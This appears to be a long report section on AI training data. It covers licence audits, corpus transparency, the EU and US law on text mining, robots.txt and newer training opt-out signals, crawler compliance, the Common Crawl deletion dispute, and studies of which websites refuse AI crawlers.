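In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers and lawyers, audited the legal terms of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly collections of instructions, questions and answers for post-training. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of them, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A developer who relied on those labels could easily have broken an author's terms without knowing it.

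A second audit, from 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. The text datasets were again mainly for post-training. Fewer than a third of all the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80 percent of the material across the whole collection came from sources that restrict commercial use. The number of languages and countries represented had grown, but their shares had hardly become more even since 2013. Neither audit measures the licences of the web pages in a pretraining corpus. The group's audit of those pages looked at what websites allow crawlers to do.

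### Corpora that outsiders cannot audit

All of these audits require access to the text, which the leading companies keep private. The companies do sometimes release a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses, which offers a clue to the text. Developers build this list from a large sample of text, and a phrase gets its own token only if it is common in that sample, so a token for a spam slogan suggests that the sample contained a lot of spam. Researchers have used such tokens to infer that companies' Chinese text is polluted. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) applies the idea directly to corpora by building a vocabulary from a sample and looking up online what its tokens refer to. A released vocabulary gives only a hint about a secret corpus, because a company may build the vocabulary from different text than it trains on.

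Outsiders who cannot inspect a corpus depend on what its developer discloses, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on this disclosure. Training data has been a weak area in all three editions, according to the project's own site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top. Stanford HAI notes that Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4. A high rank does not guarantee an open corpus, since the Index also covers areas such as model access and monitoring.

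*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 models or groups of models that anyone can download against 24 of the Index's requirements about pretraining. The 14 whose developers also share data and code met 16 requirements on average, and the other 27 met five. Most of the 27 had a stated corpus size, but only five had an adequate explanation of how the corpus was acquired, and none had an adequate breakdown of it by subject.

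Newer releases were often less informative than older ones. In 24 comparisons between a model and its successor, the score fell in 11 and rose in 6. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the share of each, which let RedPajama's builders imitate the corpus, but the later Llama reports that Islam and Zaman examined gave no such list. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and both researchers then checked every score against the documents. A low score means that the documents did not meet the Index's requirements, which are worded so strictly that even the fully open models failed the one on languages.

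The European Union has required a public summary of training content for new models since 2 August 2025, but authorities could not enforce the requirement for the first year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found late in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had offered only brief descriptions, far short of what the official form requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026.

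The count had risen to 39 when enforcement began in August 2026. There is no central register, and some summaries were so hard to find that AIAL came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's by accident. AIAL still lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models whose summaries it could not find.

The form collects little that an auditor could use. For each kind of data, it records a size band, a cut-off date and yes-or-no answers about types of source, as Maynard explains in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset that compares the summaries. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 reports every type of source and the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. GPT-6 Astra is also in the largest band for text. That band has no upper limit, so either model's text corpus could be several times larger than the other's. Neither summary would let a reader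 estimate how much African American English a corpus contains, or check whether the text labelled as Shona is in Shona.

Regulators can request information that the public can't see. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission can now also evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

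## How websites refuse AI training, 2019 to 2026

Robots.txt began as a way to keep crawlers from overloading servers, and for 25 years it had little to do with copyright. That changed with a 2019 European law that lets companies copy public web pages for automated analysis unless the owner objects in a form that software can read. The law does not mention robots.txt, but the file was the only such form that most websites already had. AI companies later offered it as an opt-out to everyone, including Americans, although US law has no such rule.

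### The European rule

The EU's copyright directive of April 2019 has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of text or data. Article 3 lets universities, libraries and similar institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets everyone else, including companies, copy anything they can lawfully access and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the owner has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means".

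The EU's 2019 copyright directive predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and lawyers have argued over whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The AI Act of 2024 is based on the assumption that it can. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for detecting and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. The Act's preamble extends this requirement to models trained outside the EU, though it is doubtful that a preamble can extend the reach of copyright law that far.

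A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the Act. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), its signatories promise to follow websites' machine-readable preferences, and they include most of the largest American and European model companies. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

Neither law lists the formats that count as machine-readable. The question reached court in Germany when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures while building an image dataset. The picture agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated copying. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that such a sentence might be machine-readable, since software can now interpret English. The appeal court took a stricter view in December 2025, because Kneschke had not shown that software could have read the terms in 2021, when LAION copied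 the picture. On that reasoning, a sentence that was not a valid opt-out in 2021 could be one today.

### Fair use in the United States

American courts apply the fair use doctrine to mining, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. The law has no opt-out rule for mining. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. That June another judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, a third judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown little harm to their market, but he added that training without permission would often be unlawful. None of the three judges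 based the decision on whether an owner had opted out.

Two other rulings concern a US law that forbids people to circumvent a technical measure controlling access to a copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken this law by ignoring the robots.txt on Ziff Davis's sites. In December 2025 a judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. According to the technology blog Techdirt, another judge in July 2026 dismissed Google's suit under the same law against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results. Google may file it again.

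The largest case about web pages is still undecided. In September 2026, *The New York Times*, Ziff Davis and other news publishers asked a court to rule without a trial that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyright. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) describes a public version of their brief, filed on 16 October, in which the publishers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its search engine, Bing, and ran a secret crawler for OpenAI. If so, a newspaper that refused every crawler OpenAI announced could still have supplied it with articles by staying in Bing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* (Guo, 2026) reports that rightsholders filed further AI suits that month.

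An opt-out can therefore determine whether copying is legal in the EU, but in the United States its effect depends mostly on whether the company that reads it chooses to comply, at least until a court gives it more legal weight.

### Refusing one crawler at a time

In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler and explained how to keep it out. A website could add two lines to robots.txt:

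```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Many site owners blocked GPTBot at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches web crawling GPTBot* noted at the time that this might not keep a page out of training data, because so many others scrape the web. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 by then. Google followed on 28 September with Google-Extended, a label that site owners can use to tell Google not to train its Gemini models on their pages. The label looks like the name of a crawler, but Google's ordinary search crawler still fetches the pages.

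The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, welcomed these controls in December 2023, although it thinks scraping for AI training is lawful. It argued that whether an act should be illegal is a separate question from whether people find it rude, and that site owners should have an automatic way to make their wishes known. Robots.txt had served a similar purpose since 1994.

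To block AI crawlers through robots.txt, a site owner has to learn each company's crawler name and update the file when a new one appears. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI said it had pioneered this use of robots.txt but called it incomplete, since many creators do not control the sites that carry their work, and other people quote and repost it. In May 2024 the company announced Media Manager, a tool meant to solve that problem by recognising copyrighted text, images, audio and video wherever they appeared. Seven months later the tool had not been released, according to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), and a former employee doubted that it had been a priority.

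Publishers can also refuse in their terms of service, with a sentence such as "You may not use this site's content to train AI models." This can cover every company and any use, but most crawlers never read it, and a court may doubt that a crawler's operator agreed to a contract it did not see. Some publishers now want to test whether such terms are binding. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes new terms that permit crawling only for search. The publishers plan to bill AI companies for crawling for any other purpose and sue those that don't pay.

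### Refusing a purpose

A better signal would let a website refuse AI training no matter which crawler fetched the page. Several groups have designed such signals, and the main difficulty has been getting AI companies to read them.

The oldest is the TDM Reservation Protocol, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium wrote to put Article 4 into practice. A server can add this line to the information it sends with each page:

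```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

The value 1 means the owner reserves the right to mine the page. A second line can point to a licence for companies that want to pay. The owner can also put the reservation in the page's code, so it can differ from page to page, which suits a publisher that sells some articles and gives others away. But the protocol is a community group's report, not an official web standard. It also covers all kinds of mining, so an owner cannot use it to refuse AI training while allowing other analysis.

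Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, has tried both blocking and signalling. Visitors' requests pass through its servers before they reach a site, so it can refuse to deliver the page. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new sites whether to admit AI crawlers, and it blocks them by default. Blocking works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, if Cloudflare recognises them, but a crawler that imitates an ordinary browser may get through. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that blocking can also stop AI crawlers that the owner meant to admit.

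In September 2025 Cloudflare added Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that separates three uses: building a search index, supplying text to a model while it answers a question, and training. A site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data can write:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Cloudflare declares in the accompanying text that this is a reservation of rights under Article 4, which may help in a European court. The declaration has little effect on crawlers whose software was written for the older format. Google's software, for example, ignores any line in robots.txt that it does not recognise.

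The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which had published robots.txt as a standard in 2022, set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, nearly two years ago. It split the job into two drafts. Keller and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Vocabulary*, define the uses that an owner can allow or refuse. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Attachment*, explain how to attach a preference to a page, either in the information that the server sends or in robots.txt. Their example allows crawling and refuses training:

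```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The group has found the definitions harder than the format. Search engines already use AI at many stages, so a rule against "AI" would also remove a site from search. In a blog post, the IETF concluded that preferences should address what the processing is for and leave the choice of tools to the programmer. By November 2026 the group had nearly agreed on what counts as training and, after more heated argument, on what counts as search. Cooper reports that it was still divided over how to define a finished model's use of pages, for example when a chatbot looks something up.

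Even a finished standard would have gaps. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), the April version of the first draft, cautions that a company can follow preferences only in formats its software supports. It also notes that a preference in robots.txt comes from the server, so it doesn't show whether a page's author agrees. The second draft, which defines the actual line, had lapsed by August 2026, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*. IETF drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

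To be safe, publishers have to use many opt-out signals at once. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, recommends thirteen techniques, including plain-language notices, firewalls and opt-outs embedded in PDF files.

### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would follow a single training opt-out. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written it and sent it to the IETF that day, and he told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had begun to support it. His example is:

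```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley puts a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go, so this group of rules disallows training on the whole site except the press kit. This solves the problem of discarded lines, because existing software can already read User-Agent, Allow and Disallow. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the draft as introducing "no new directive names and no new grammar".

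Under Kelley's draft, a site that does nothing expresses no preference, even if it already refuses every crawler with an asterisk, because the asterisk does not match the new name. Every robots.txt file in existence on 30 October therefore expressed no preference under this rule, however many AI crawlers it blocked. The line governs what a company does with the text after a crawler fetches the page. It doesn't prevent the fetching, so owners who want to save bandwidth still have to block crawlers by name.

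The companies will read the same line differently, as Sasson and Rijo explain.

| Company | Planned start | Effect of the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses training of future Gemini models and also the use of pages from its search index in Gemini's answers |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Refuses training; a separate setting covers use in answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Refuses training; existing rules for GPTBot stay in force |
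| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | Refuses training |

Google treats the new line as a refusal of Google-Extended, which now covers both training and answers in the Gemini app. A site owner who wants to refuse training but still allow Gemini to use the site in answers has to add a rule explicitly allowing Google-Extended, which also permits training. In 2026, after pressure from Britain's competition regulator, Google built a separate control for the AI summaries in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

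Under Microsoft's plan, its older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, will stop keeping text away from AI on 1 March 2027. If Microsoft finds one of the new preferences anywhere on a site before then, it ignores the old tags on all of the site's pages. A publisher that converts its site a few pages at a time would therefore leave the remaining pages unprotected.

The announcement has less official standing than some of the coverage implied. Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF, which receives more than a thousand a year. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley) carries a notice on its page that the IETF has not endorsed it and that it has "no formal standing". AIPREF had adopted its own two drafts by rough consensus but had not yet discussed this one. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Alex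 Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called the companies' decision to back the draft first "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper thinks the official status may not matter, since four companies of this size can make a format standard by using it.

She is more troubled by the missing preference for search. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market, and they could have borrowed AIPREF's nearly finished definition of search. Site owners could then have declared in one place that search engines may use a page but AI developers may not train on it. Cooper also observes that the industry's attention has moved to what models do with pages after training. The line a newspaper uses to refuse training under Kelley's draft does not cover a chatbot that fetches and summarises that morning's article.

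The opt-out also doesn't cover every way AI companies get text. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called it "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using Common Crawl, though he still thinks it is worth adding. OpenAI's promise to apply GPTBot refusals to public datasets goes somewhat further than he acknowledges, but it predates the shared line. Meta has not committed to the opt-out. On 2 November, *The New York Times* and three other newspapers sued Brave, which runs a search engine and a browser, accusing it of selling scraped articles to AI companies and getting around paywalls, according to *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026).

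### Whether crawlers obey

Whether a crawler reads robots.txt at all is the easiest thing to measure. Over 30 days, ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic for publishers, counted about a billion requests from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on more than 50 publishers' properties. Abu-Fadel reports that 0.15 percent of those requests were for robots.txt.

ScalePost's figure is poor evidence that AI crawlers either neglect robots.txt or obey it. A crawler needs the file only about once a day, and may then fetch thousands of pages. The figure comes to 1.5 million requests for the file, or nearly a thousand per property per day, which is far more than four companies with a few crawlers each would need. However, the average could hide a crawler that never requests the file, and a crawler can request the file without obeying it.

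In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on a university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The stricter the instruction, the less often the bots followed it. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file at all. The study covered only one institution's sites. It also tracked only bots that identified themselves, so it probably understates how often bots overall disobey robots.txt.

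Some crawlers hide their names. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had listed, used their robots.txt files to bar all crawlers, and asked Perplexity, an AI search company, about them. Perplexity's service answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that when Perplexity's crawler was blocked, the company switched to one disguised as a Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that a program fetching a page to answer a user's question is acting for that user, as a browser does. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has a reason to find them, but its test is simple enough for others to repeat.

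TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge bots, estimated that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13 percent of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 percent at the end of 2024. Many of those bots fetch pages for live answers, and their operators often argue, as Perplexity does, that robots.txt does not apply to such visits. The totals are therefore a poor measure of crawling for pretraining. Evidence from 2025 suggests that the named training crawlers of the largest American companies are among the bots more likely to obey robots.txt. Website owners have more reason to worry about anonymous scrapers and the companies that buy from them.

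### The dispute over Common Crawl

Many of the publishers that blocked Common Crawl's crawler also wanted the nonprofit to delete the pages it already had, and some sent lawyers' letters. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received so that people who use the archive would know about them. Developers still decide for themselves whether to honor the requests.

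On 4 November *The Atlantic* published "The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work", an investigation by Alex Reisner. Reisner made two main charges against Common Crawl. The first was that its archive contains paywalled articles. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor, then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. CCBot does not run scripts, so it receives the full article. The second was that Common Crawl had misled publishers about deletion. Reisner wrote that it "appears to be lying to publishers about its activities". Its search page showed no captures for several publishers that had asked for removal, but their articles were still in the files, which seemed not to have changed since 2016.

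Skrenta (2025) replied on behalf of Common Crawl the same day, in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied lying and wrote that CCBot does not log in to sites or evade restrictions by any method. The archive's files are in a format that its staff cannot edit "without breaking their integrity", so they leave the addresses out of later crawls and hide them from the public search tools. He argued that a "no captures" result describes the index and is not proof of deletion.

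The two men disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Both accounts of the paywalls can be true, because a crawler that ignores a script hasn't broken into anything, but it has taken text that the publisher meant to sell. Skrenta's own explanation confirms that the articles are still in the archive. Hiding them from the search page has little effect on AI developers, who download whole crawls from a list of files. The file format makes deletion tedious for a small staff with petabytes of data, but still possible. Each file holds many thousands of pages, and the index records where each begins, so removing one page means rewriting the file and correcting the index. Elsewhere in his reply, Skrenta himself calls deletion complex rather than impossible. Whether Common Crawl lied depends on what it told each publisher, but a publisher who asked for removal and then saw "no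 captures" had good reason to think the articles were gone.

On 29 April 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for American newspapers and magazines, wrote to Skrenta on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The group's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) accuses the nonprofit of enabling widespread infringement and of failing to remove material it had already taken. The group also asked Common Crawl to state in the registry that using listed publishers' text for AI training breaches its terms, and to enforce those terms, according to PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl*. Meeting that demand would take Common Crawl's engineers less work than deletion, and it would give developers a clear warning.

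In June, lawyers for Digital Content Next, whose members include the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and NPR, demanded that Common Crawl immediately stop collecting or sharing the group's members' protected content and delete what the archive holds (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The lawyers were also examining whether Common Crawl had made misleading statements to publishers. By then the registry included the BBC, *The Guardian*, Reuters and more than 900 news sites that the News/Media Alliance had entered together. In a public response that quarter, Skrenta reported that Common Crawl was refining the registry and contributing to AIPREF.

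### Why old copies remain

Deleting articles from Common Crawl would now achieve less than the publishers hope, because other datasets have already been built from its crawls. Google made C4 from the April 2019 crawl, and FineWeb draws on 96 crawls. Thousands of people have downloaded these corpora or parts of them. A change to robots.txt affects only later crawls, and nobody notifies those who hold copies when a newspaper makes such a change or joins a registry. Models already trained on the articles also keep whatever they learned.

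European law may let a website owner refuse AI training even after a page has been crawled. Each developer who downloads an old crawl makes a new copy, so an opt-out in force on that day arguably applies to it. But an archived page has only the opt-out signals that were present when it was crawled, and crawls made before the shared opt-out of 2026 will not include it. The developer has to check the live site for the owner's current wishes. Some corpus builders have started to do this, though a developer who relies on American fair use has no clear legal duty to check.

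### Opt-in and opt-out

Many publishers think crawler operators should ask permission before collecting their work. Jason Kint, head of Digital Content Next, rejects the assumption that anyone may collect and sell costly work "simply because it is technically accessible", according to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*. Springer makes the same complaint about Kelley's draft, which he reads as permitting training until an owner objects.

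One argument for opt-in is that opt-out puts the work on hundreds of millions of websites instead of a few dozen AI developers with large budgets. The websites have to learn the crawlers' names, follow changes in thirteen techniques and notice that NoArchive stops working in March. A novelist whose work appears on other people's sites cannot opt out of most of them. The argument is much stronger because copies are permanent. Owners who are asked too late can't undo the training, but a developer who has to wait for permission can still train on the page next year.

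The argument against requiring owners to opt in is that few state any preference, and a developer has no practical way to ask a hobbyist who last updated her site in 2009. An opt-in rule would remove every page with no stated preference from the corpora, including pages whose owners would not have minded. Large publishers would be paid, since they have lawyers and archives worth licensing, and the largest AI companies could afford to pay them. Researchers and small developers would have much less text to train on.

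EFF adds that a rule against AI crawlers is hard to confine to AI. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, writes that journalists, security researchers and price-comparison services all depend on automated access to public pages. She accepts that AI bots strain some websites and may damage their business, but objects to companies writing their business models into internet standards. There is already evidence of the side effects she fears. Techdirt, citing Nieman Lab's reporting, says that more than 340 local US news sites limit the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages. It adds that major newspapers that did so earlier had feared AI companies would take articles from the archive's copies.

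Noble's examples are stronger arguments against blocking crawlers than against requiring opt-in for training. A rule that names a purpose, as AIPREF and Kelley propose, could require permission for training without restricting archives or price comparison. Publishers block the Internet Archive because they do not trust AI companies to respect anything weaker. The argument about silence is harder to answer, because any rule has to assume something about owners who have stated no preference, and either assumption will be wrong for millions of people. Opt-in favors the owner's control, while opt-out favors a larger and more varied corpus. The 2019 directive chose opt-out for companies when mining mostly meant extracting facts and statistics. That choice seems harder to defend now that a model trained on a newspaper can answer questions readers used to take to the newspaper. A compromise, such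 as opt-in for professional publishers and opt-out for everyone else, would at least limit the duty to ask permission to owners who can be readily contacted.

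## Which websites refuse, and what their absence changes, 2023 to 2026

Most websites still state no preference about AI training. Those that refuse include many of the largest news sites, which supply far more text to a corpus than an ordinary site does. Researchers have counted refusals since 2024, and a study from November 2026 found that the company hosting the site had often set the refusal. In those cases, the site's owner may never have made a decision.

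### The first year of refusals

The Data Provenance Initiative, the volunteer group behind the licence audits, made the first large count of refusals in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of the domains that all three corpora shared. The team used the Internet Archive's copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service monthly from 2016 to April 2024.

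A token counted as restricted if its source site's robots.txt completely barred at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The restricted share of tokens in each corpus rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among tokens from the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. Among news tokens from these domains, it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

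Differences between the largest domains and the rest of the web help explain the gap. Half of the top 2,000 domains in each corpus were news sites or periodicals, compared with 5 percent of the random sample, and a quarter had paywalls, compared with fewer than 2 percent. These sites sell what they publish, so they have more to lose when a chatbot can repeat it.

The figure of 25 percent overstates what a corpus builder would have lost in 2024, because it includes all the tokens from sites that barred only OpenAI. In C4's largest domains, sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9 percent of the tokens, sites that barred Common Crawl supplied 13.3 percent, and sites that barred Meta supplied 4.1 percent. All three corpora came from Common Crawl, so a new corpus made the same way would have lost about half the headline figure.

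Some of these differences look like oversights. Among sites that barred any of the seven, about 90 percent barred OpenAI but only about half barred Meta, probably because fewer owners knew the name of Meta's crawler. Another 4.5 percent of sites tried to bar Anthropic by blocking "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", but did not block ClaudeBot. Anthropic told the researchers that the first two names were not its own.

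Terms of service were much stricter than robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues estimated that terms restricting crawling or AI use covered about 45 percent of C4, plus or minus around 15 percentage points. Crawlers rarely read these terms, so the additional restrictions matter mainly if courts enforce them.

The team also forecast that by April 2025 another 2 to 4 percent of all tokens would become restricted, and another 7 to 11 percent of tokens from the largest domains. The main studies since then have counted websites instead of tokens, so they cannot confirm the forecast, but they show which kinds of site later refused.

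### Reputable and unreliable news

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 sites known for false or misleading stories. The classification came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites.

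After OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, the share of reputable sites that refused at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent that September to 50 percent by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Differences in the sites' popularity do not fully explain the gap. The researchers suggest that misinformation sites may lack the awareness, the technical skill or the wish to refuse. A site that publishes to persuade also has less reason than a newspaper to keep its articles out of a chatbot.

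The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is much smaller in how their servers respond to crawlers. The team requested each home page under the name ClaudeBot and compared the response with the one an unknown research crawler received. Servers blocked ClaudeBot at 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites. Yet only about 3 percent of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot in robots.txt. This difference may arise because hosting or security companies block AI crawlers for customers who have never thought about the matter.

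Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites barred GPTBot and 9.5 percent barred CCBot. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter barred GPTBot. Only 4 percent of shopping sites barred it, compared with more than 14 percent of news and politics sites. The researchers also had Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for 3,668 news outlets.

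| Rating of the news outlet | Share that bars GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Both studies depend on the same ratings, which involve human judgement and concentrate on English-language outlets, so the studies are not independent evidence about which outlets are reliable. But the differences are large enough that moderate errors in the ratings would not remove them.

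Some websites refuse most AI companies but not all. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers and barred others, which they attribute to licensing deals. A company that can afford such deals keeps good reporting in its training data, while a university team that relies on Common Crawl may lose it.

News publishers have since become stricter. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in January that 79 percent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites barred at least one training crawler. Reuters and *Time* now block all AI bots except those they have approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). Publishers also seem to have noticed Common Crawl. Its crawler, CCBot, is now the most widely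 refused on the sites that the IPTC monitors. 41.3 percent of them refuse it, slightly more than refuse OpenAI's GPTBot. In 2024, OpenAI's crawlers were refused much more often than CCBot.

### Refusals that platforms set

Popular sites and news outlets are a poor guide to the rest of the web. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) measured ordinary sites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, which share the European opt-out rule. In October 2026, Lawenda took all five countries' domains in recent Common Crawl releases, added some Polish domains from other sources, and reached 3,445,751 sites.

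A site counted as refusing if its robots.txt blocked a named AI crawler or if it had another explicit refusal, such as a Content Signal against training. A rule against all crawlers did not count because it does not mention AI. By this definition, 45,837 sites refused, or 1.3 percent. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

To work out who had written each refusal, Lawenda then compared the files with the templates of hosting companies and shop platforms and looked for identical files on different sites. These companies' default settings produced 78 percent of the refusals in the Czech Republic, 71 percent in Slovakia, and 15 to 20 percent in each of the other countries. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a platform setting the signal on behalf of its users.

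Most of the Czech and Slovak cases come from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Archived copies of 25 shops' robots.txt files show that a Content Signal allowing search and refusing training appeared on nearly all of them between August and September 2026. Shoptet sets these two values by default and leaves the value for AI answers unset. A trial shop opened on 5 November had the two values already selected. Shop owners can change them, but only about 1 percent of Shoptet shops have a Content Signal that permits everything. The other shops that don't refuse training have no Content Signal.

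Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84 percent and the Slovak rate 0.88 percent, close to Germany's. The fivefold gap between the Czech and German national totals is therefore not evidence that Czech site owners object to AI training five times as often. The pattern is nearly the same in Czechia and Slovakia, although their laws differ on the form an opt-out must take, because Shoptet serves both markets.

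The effect of a default is clearest in a comparison between platforms.

| Platform | Refusal setting | Share of sites with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Slovak shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 62.4% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
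| Squarespace | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.2% |

The figure for Cloudflare is too low because its file also bars CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so sites that use the file rarely appear on a list taken from Common Crawl. Lawenda could measure this bias in Slovakia because the country's registry publishes all its domain names. In a random sample of 10,000 of those domains, 47 sites used Cloudflare's file, and 46 of them were missing from the Common Crawl list.

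The bias also lowers the overall refusal rate. In the random sample, 4.30 percent of the sites that could be reached refused AI training, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list, so a count based on the list would miss about a third of the refusals. Almost all of the difference came from sites that bar CCBot. Platform defaults accounted for 30 percent of refusals in the random sample, compared with 71 percent on the list.

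The other four countries' figures are probably too low for the same reason, but their registries do not publish full lists, so nobody knows by how much. The 2024 audit largely avoided the problem, because Common Crawl had collected the pages in all three corpora before GPTBot appeared and many websites began refusing crawlers.

Popular sites refused far more often in these countries too. Sites on Tranco, a ranking of the most visited websites, were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31 percent refused.

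A platform's default is weak evidence of what a shop's owner wants, because the owner may not know the setting exists or may be glad for a model to learn about the shop's products. The absence of a refusal is also weak evidence of permission, since the site's owner may not have known there was a choice. Lawenda did not survey owners and notes that whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision is legally unsettled. If European courts decide it does not, most of the refusals on the Czech list could lose their legal force.

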